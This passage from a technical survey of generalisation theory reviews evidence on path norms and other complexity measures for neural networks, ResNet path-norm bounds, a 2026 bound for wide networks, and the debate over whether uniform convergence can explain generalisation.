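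Each measure's score is Kendall's τ, which is based on checking, for pairs of networks, whether the one with the larger measure also had the larger gap. It is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if none does and 0 if half do. The second column below averages scores from comparisons in which only one setting changes, and the last three columns give the scores for three of those settings.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time | Depth | Width | Dropout |
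| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.833 |
| Length of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.170 | −0.516 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 |
| A measure of sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.148 |

Sharpness is the sensitivity of the training loss to small changes in the weights. The path norm ranked 69% of all pairs correctly, well above chance, and it was the only norm in the study with a positive score for every setting. But much of this success comes from depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362 over all pairs, almost as much as the path norm. Its score in the second column would be much lower, at 0.11.

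For width, which matters most here, the path norm ordered the two networks the same way as their generalisation gaps in 59% of pairs. Assuming that the wider network has the smaller gap did equally well, with a score of 0.171.

This path norm also differs from the ones in the theorems for two-layer networks. It is the square root of the sum, over all paths, of the squared product of the weights along each path, which for a two-layer network is √(Σ a_k² ‖w_k‖²). Unlike the scaled variation norm, it shrinks when a neuron is split into equal copies with the same total output. The correlation is therefore only indirect evidence for the variation norm.

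In most pairs of networks, the one whose weights had moved further from their starting values had the smaller generalisation gap, even though distance had been a successful measure across widths in the 2018 experiments. One reason is that more dropout generally reduced the gap but moved the weights further. The studies also used different measures, because the 2018 bound multiplies the distance by the size of the output weights.

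In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that an average score can hide complete failures, so they judged each measure by its worst comparison. No measure they tested was reliable by that standard. The path norm performed particularly poorly on fully connected networks of increasing depth.

*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the same standard to networks trained on medical images. Path-based and flatness-based measures were the most robust, and measures based on the total length of the weights were the least robust. Many measures still got at least one comparison between groups of networks entirely wrong.

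### Does the norm cause the gap?

Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate cause from correlation. They tested how much a measure helps to predict which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two of their settings, such as depth and dropout, are already known. They reported the lowest score across the choices of known settings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The path norm scored 0.024, compared with 0.013 for distance from the starting weights and 0.054 for the best sharpness measure in the table above. Random numbers scored less than 0.001, and the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points scored 0.050. The path norm therefore contains some information about the gap that no two settings explain.

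This is weak evidence of causation. The test doesn't measure the direction of the relationship, so a bound based on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input scored higher (0.036) than the path norm, even though it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. A factor outside the seven settings could also control both the norm and the gap.

A more direct test is to change the norm and measure the gap between training and test accuracy. In the earlier experiment by E and colleagues, the penalty cut this gap from 15.5 percentage points to 0.5 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly by worsening the fit to the training data. With 100 MNIST images, the gap rose from 21 points to 25.

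Jiang and colleagues warn that experiments that add a penalty to the training loss are hard to interpret. The penalty can make the loss harder to minimise, and if it has no effect, the training algorithm may already have been controlling the penalised quantity.

### Path norms of ResNets

In *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (2023), Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues extended the path-norm bound to networks with skip connections, pooling and many outputs. This let them evaluate the bound on ResNets, a widely used family of deep convolutional networks, trained on about 1.27 million ImageNet photographs.

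For the 18-layer ResNet-18, the bound on the gap in cross-entropy loss is about 0.12 times the l1 path norm. The norm would have to be around 10 or less for the bound to be informative, but it was 1.3 × 10³⁰. For the deeper ResNets, the norm exceeded the largest value that the computer's 32-bit number format can represent, about 3 × 10³⁸.

Gonon and colleagues considerably reduced the path norm of ResNet-18 by repeatedly deleting its smallest weights and retraining it. After 19 rounds the path norm was about 10¹⁷, and for the first 11 rounds test accuracy was higher than the full network's. A good ResNet can therefore have a far smaller path norm than ordinary training gives it, but the norm is still far too large to give a useful bound.

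Depth makes these numbers much worse than those for two-layer networks. The l1 path norm sums over every route through the network as if one input could activate all of them at once, and the number of routes multiplies with each layer. The ResNet results show that the path-norm bound is not useful for modern deep networks, but they are weaker evidence about the variation norm of a two-layer network, where each route passes through a single hidden neuron.

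### A bound below 1 for very wide networks

As described earlier, the bound that Lei and Xie published in April 2026 measures neurons by their movement from the starting weights. It depends on

κ = Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖,

where w_k⁰ is the starting value of w_k. For a ReLU network with one output, no offsets and inputs of length 1, they prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most

‖a‖ √(S/n) + κ (2 + √5 + c_m √s) / √n.

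Here ‖a‖ and κ are the largest values the class allows. S is the sum of the neurons' squared outputs at their starting weights, averaged over the training inputs. The number s is the share of the inputs' total squared length that lies along their strongest common direction. The factor c_m grows only as the square root of log m, from about 8 at 64 neurons to about 12 at 262,144.

The first term accounts for training the output weights. Even if the hidden weights stay fixed, the network can fit the labels by combining its random starting neurons in different ways.

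Lei and Xie write that this term does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard way to set the starting weights. This is true if the hidden weights have variance 2/m and ‖a‖ stays fixed. But in the usual version, the hidden weights have variance 2/d and the output weights 2/m. Then S is m/d, ‖a‖ is about √2, and the term grows as √m. The term starts out so small that this growth hardly matters at ordinary widths. The next table gives rough values before training for 13,007 images of 1,024 pixels, the size of one of their datasets.

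| Width | Scaled variation norm | Gap bound from that norm | Contribution of the new bound's first term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 13 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 4,096 | 102 | 3.6 | 0.05 |
| 262,144 | 817 | 29 | 0.4 |

Under these assumptions, the bound from the ordinary norm is vacuous even before training if the network has more than about 300 neurons. The new bound is not vacuous at that stage for any width in the table, but it allows little movement. At 262,144 neurons, the total stays below 1 only if κ stays in single figures.

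The new bound also improves on the 2018 one, because κ is never larger than ‖a‖ ‖W − W⁰‖. The two are equal if every neuron has the same output weight and moves the same distance. If the output weights are equal but only one neuron moves, κ is smaller by a factor of √m. The new bound also doesn't have the extra √(m/n).

Lei and Xie's lower bound applies to all networks for which ‖W − W⁰‖ is at most R_W and ‖a‖ is at most R_V. Let r_0 be the length of the shortest starting weight vector. If R_W is at least r_0, the complexity is at least

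(R_W − r_0) R_V / (4√2 √n) + (R_V / (2√2)) √(S/n).

One half of the proof keeps the hidden weights at their starting values and varies the output weights. The other half puts all the output weight on the neuron with the shortest starting vector and moves only that neuron. So no proof could remove the term for the starting network from a bound on this whole class. But the lower bound does not show that the result is tight for networks with a much smaller κ than the class allows.

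To test the bound, Lei and Xie trained networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Widths | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
| Longest training | 20 passes through the data | 50 passes through the data |

The experiments used images rescaled to length 1 and repeated each run with five random seeds. With all constants included, the paper's bound stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets and hardly changed as the networks widened. No earlier bound in the comparison did so. The widest network had more than 200 million parameters, about 20,000 for each training image.

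This is a real advance on the measurements of 2017 and 2018, but the test was easy. Both tasks have only two classes. Training stopped as soon as the training error fell below 0.1, so the networks did not have to fit every label, and the weights had less time to move. Lei and Xie also count any bound below 1 as meaningful, although guessing between two equally common classes gives an error rate of ½. Their experiments do not include random labels, so they show less than the 2018 experiments about whether κ separates networks that generalise well from those that do not.

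The bound also fits best for very wide networks whose neurons hardly move, but the theory of variation norms has least to offer there because the features hardly change either. Ledent and colleagues note that such networks behave approximately like kernel methods and do not outperform moderately overparametrised ones. A small κ can then explain why the network generalises, but not how it adapts to a target that depends on only a few directions.

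### The objection to uniform convergence

All the norm bounds in these experiments rest on uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every function in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argued that this approach can fail even if the class contains only the functions that training finds.

A simplified version of their main example uses a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate contains the signal, √200 y, and a million others contain independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Take 1,000 training examples and one step of gradient descent from zero, which makes the weights proportional to the average of y_i x_i. The classifier is correct when y f(x) is positive. Its typical values are

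| Input | y f(x) |
| --- | --- |
| New example | 200 ± 32 |
| Training example | 1,200 ± 32 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | −800 ± 32 |

The classifier makes almost no errors on new examples, because their noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise it has memorised. But it misclassifies every training example if we reverse the signs of the example's noise coordinates.

The reversed training set is exactly as likely as the original. Training on it would produce a second classifier that makes almost no errors on new examples but gets every example in the original set wrong. A class that covers the classifiers training produces on typical datasets has to include both. On the original training set, the second classifier has a training error of 1 and a test error near 0, so any bound on the absolute difference between the two errors that holds for the whole class must be close to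 1.

A norm bound fails here in just this way. The usual bound for linear classifiers, 2‖w‖R/(γ√n), is about 1.8 in this example.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the moved points, although it made few errors on test points. In deeper networks trained on MNIST, they found that the norms grew with the number of training examples, so fast that the bounds rose while the test error fell.

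The objection casts doubt on explanations of unpenalised networks with large norms, but not on the guarantees for networks whose penalty keeps the norm small. If the norm and the margin stay fixed as the number of examples grows, the Rademacher complexity tends to zero, so uniform convergence provably holds. This result does not rule out the example because ‖w‖R/γ is about 29 there, close to √n, which is 32.

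It also applies only to two-sided bounds. The second classifier does far better on new examples than on the original training set, so its test error minus its training error is about −1. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, a low training error with a high test error.

### Two ways to keep uniform convergence

In reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) applies uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate of the trained predictor and separately bounds the difference between the two. In the example above, averaging the weights over the noise while holding the labels fixed removes the memorised noise and leaves a classifier that uses only the signal coordinate. This classifier is the same for every training set, so uniform convergence holds trivially. It makes no errors, and the trained classifier agrees with it on almost every new example.

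This approach suits two-layer networks in principle, because a network with a huge norm can be close to a function with a small norm. To use it, one would have to construct the small-norm function for a trained network and prove that the function and the network usually agree on new inputs. Negrea and colleagues did this for a linear classifier like the one above and for linear regression.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues took another route in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021). They consider only functions that fit every training label exactly and have norm at most B. This excludes the troublesome second classifier, which fits none of the original labels. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove under suitable conditions that the test error of all such functions is at most about

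B² R² / n,

where R² is the average squared length of the many weak input directions that the model uses to fit noise.

A short calculation shows why this can be accurate. Suppose that the weak parts of the n training inputs have length R and are nearly perpendicular to one another. To fit noise of variance σ², the model can add up these vectors, each multiplied by its label's noise and divided by R². The squared norm of this sum is about nσ²/R². If the signal needs weights of squared norm B_0², the total is B² = B_0² + nσ²/R², and the bound becomes

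σ² + B_0² R² / n.

With enough examples, the second term can become negligible, and the bound approaches σ², the lowest possible test error. A norm that grows with √n can therefore still give a useful guarantee, provided the constant in front of the bound is essentially 1. If the constant were 2, the bound would approach 2σ², which is too large to show that fitting the noise is harmless. The standard Rademacher argument for ReLU networks introduces several such factors, and the result of Koehler and colleagues does not cover those networks.
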